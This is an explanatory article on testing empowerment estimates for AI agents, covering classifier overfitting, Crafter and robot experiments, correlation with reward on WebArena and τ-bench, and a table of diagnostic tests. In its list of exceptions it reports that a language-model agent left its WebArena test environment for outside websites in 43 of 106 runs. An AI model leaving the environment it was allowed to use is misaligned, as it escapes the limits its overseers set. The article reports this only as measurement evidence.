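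The score is in principle a lower bound on empowerment because the outcomes come from execution. But the reward is a network's prediction of that score, and the prediction can be too high. The researchers also relabel old runs with the skill that fits them best, which they acknowledge introduces bias and causes some skills to collapse. Confirming a particular value would still require a test on fresh runs.

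They compared the method with those of Mohamed and Rezende and of Zhao and colleagues. Since neither had complete public code, they wrote their own versions, which reproduced the earlier results on the pendulum. The agents then faced harder tasks:

| Task | Outcome variables | Skills Estimate Empowerment | Older methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in an arena | All 42 state variables | Went to the center | Barely moved |
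| Same robot with a ball | Ball position | Went to the ball | Did not consistently approach it |
| Gripper with three blocks | Block positions | Moved behind the blocks and stayed there | Disturbed the blocks but did not stay close |

In the gripper task, the skills then knocked the blocks in different directions. The researchers judged success by distances to the center, the ball and the blocks, which don't depend on any empowerment estimate.

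The comparison doesn't isolate estimator quality. The older methods measure what fixed action sequences can achieve, while the new method's skills react to events. Mohamed and Rezende's method was also unstable, so it used a horizon of 30 steps instead of 100. Its estimates were extremely large at the start of training, which is a warning sign.

In Crafter, a survival game with 17 actions, the agent collected materials, made tools and built shelters without task rewards. After a billion steps, it unlocked 7 to 8 of 22 achievements per episode, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier agent without task rewards. The empowerment estimate and the number of achievements rose together during training. This is good evidence that the estimate can guide an agent to useful states, but not that its value in bits is right.

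A large classifier can overfit to the starting state. In a continuous arena, almost every starting state is unique and appears in the data with only one skill, so the classifier can memorize which skill followed which state. These associations don't carry over to new runs because the agent draws its skills at random. Ji and colleagues report severe overfitting of this kind and tried two remedies.

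One remedy takes any state along a run as the starting state, which gives the classifier more varied examples. But a state in the middle of a run may already reveal the skill. Suppose a robot with two skills, "left" and "right", has reached the left end of a corridor while following "left". Its position identifies the skill, so the classifier can score 1 bit from that state alone, even though the skill has had no effect since then.

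The other remedy copies a starting state and runs new random skills from the copy. This keeps the starting state independent of the skill, as the definition of empowerment requires, but the simulator must be able to copy states. It worked best in Crafter but failed on the four-legged robot with all 42 variables.

Researchers have to choose which variables count toward empowerment. In Crafter, Ji and colleagues measured it only over the agent's inventory. Otherwise, the agent could have gained empowerment from precise control over its health, including through skills that lower its health. In the continuous tasks, they also added noise to the states when training the classifier, so that very small differences wouldn't count. These choices are reasonable, but they rely on knowledge about what matters. Executed outcomes can show that an agent controls its inventory, but not that the inventory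 was the right thing to measure.

### Agreement with task success

When direct tests are impractical, researchers often check whether agents with higher estimates also do better at tasks. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner give a theoretical reason to expect that they do. High effective empowerment implies a high average reward if rewards are spread uniformly over all states, every state is reachable and the agent is approximately rational, but real tasks may not meet these conditions.

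Researchers compared estimated empowerment with reward on WebArena, a set of copied websites where agents carry out tasks such as finding the price range of a printer. They defined empowerment as the information that a single action carries about later pages, given the agent's usual behavior. Across four language models, it correlated strongly with reward on three of the four sites, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94, but showed no clear relationship with reward on the shopping site. The researchers suggest that success there depended more on reasoning about prices than on reaching the right pages.

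Over all 16 combinations of model and site, the rank correlation between empowerment and reward was 0.39. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, it was 0.71 over six combinations. In each case, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur by chance about one time in seven if empowerment and reward were unrelated. Most measures of variety in the agents' behavior did worse, so the results favor empowerment, but the samples are small.

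The exceptions show that an estimate can be right about control and wrong about success:

- On WebArena's copy of Reddit, the model Qwen2.5-32B left the test environment for outside websites in 43 of 106 runs. Its actions did determine which pages it saw, so its estimated empowerment was high, but the pages didn't help with the task.
- In the retail part of τ-bench, smaller models invented invalid commands and received many different error messages. The messages depended on the commands, so the smaller models had higher estimates than the larger one. All the models failed at least 93 percent of the tasks.

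An agent's success or failure at a task doesn't show whether its empowerment estimate is correct. *Scaling Empowered Agents* contains mismatches in both directions. With a more flexible classifier, the estimate for the four-legged robot was higher but its behavior was worse. In Crafter, the estimate collapsed when the classifier used states from the middle of a run, but the agent still earned many achievements. The version that earned the most achievements, more than nine, used a score that no longer estimated empowerment.

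Testing the estimate on an event that should change control gives more specific evidence than an overall correlation. In another experiment by Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, agents had to find and enter a password to use a site's administration pages. The estimate averaged 0.154 bits for entering a valid password and −0.112 bits for entering an invalid one. The difference has the right sign, since logging in gives access to many new pages. But the true value can't be negative, so the estimates for invalid passwords are on average at least 0.11 bits too low, an error more than 70% as large as the average estimate for a valid password.

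### Choosing a test

The table lists common symptoms, their most likely causes and the test that best distinguishes those causes from the alternatives.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate stays above zero after shuffling and retraining | Chance differences in limited data, or memorization | Repeat with more data; ordinary sampling bias should halve when the data doubles |
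| Shuffled data gives zero, but a disconnected device still scores high | The model assumes control in states that look familiar | Execute every action on the device and decode the outcomes |
| A model's internal state reveals the action, but the real outcome doesn't | The model's memory stores the action | Compute the outcome code from the real final observation only |
| Rescaling the code changes the estimate | The method assumes a fixed amount of noise in the code | Repeat the same actions and measure the scatter of the encoded outcomes |
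| Two independent copies give much less than twice the estimate | A ceiling on the estimator | Use a small world whose exact capacity is above the suspected ceiling |
| The score is high on training runs and low on new runs | The decoder has memorized its data | Run new random skills from copies of the same starting state |
| The imagined value is high and the executed value is low | False distinctions in the model, a weak decoder or poor skills | Train a new decoder on executed runs, then train the skills in the real environment |
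| The estimate is low although different actions have visibly different results | Lost distinctions in the model, or untrained skills | Decode executed outcomes of those actions and compare the bound with the model's capacity |
| The executed value is high, but the agent barely changes anything | The resolution is too fine | Add noise in physical units to the outcomes and score them again |
| The estimate is high, but the agent fails its tasks | The agent controls things that don't matter for the task | Decode the skills from task-relevant variables alone |
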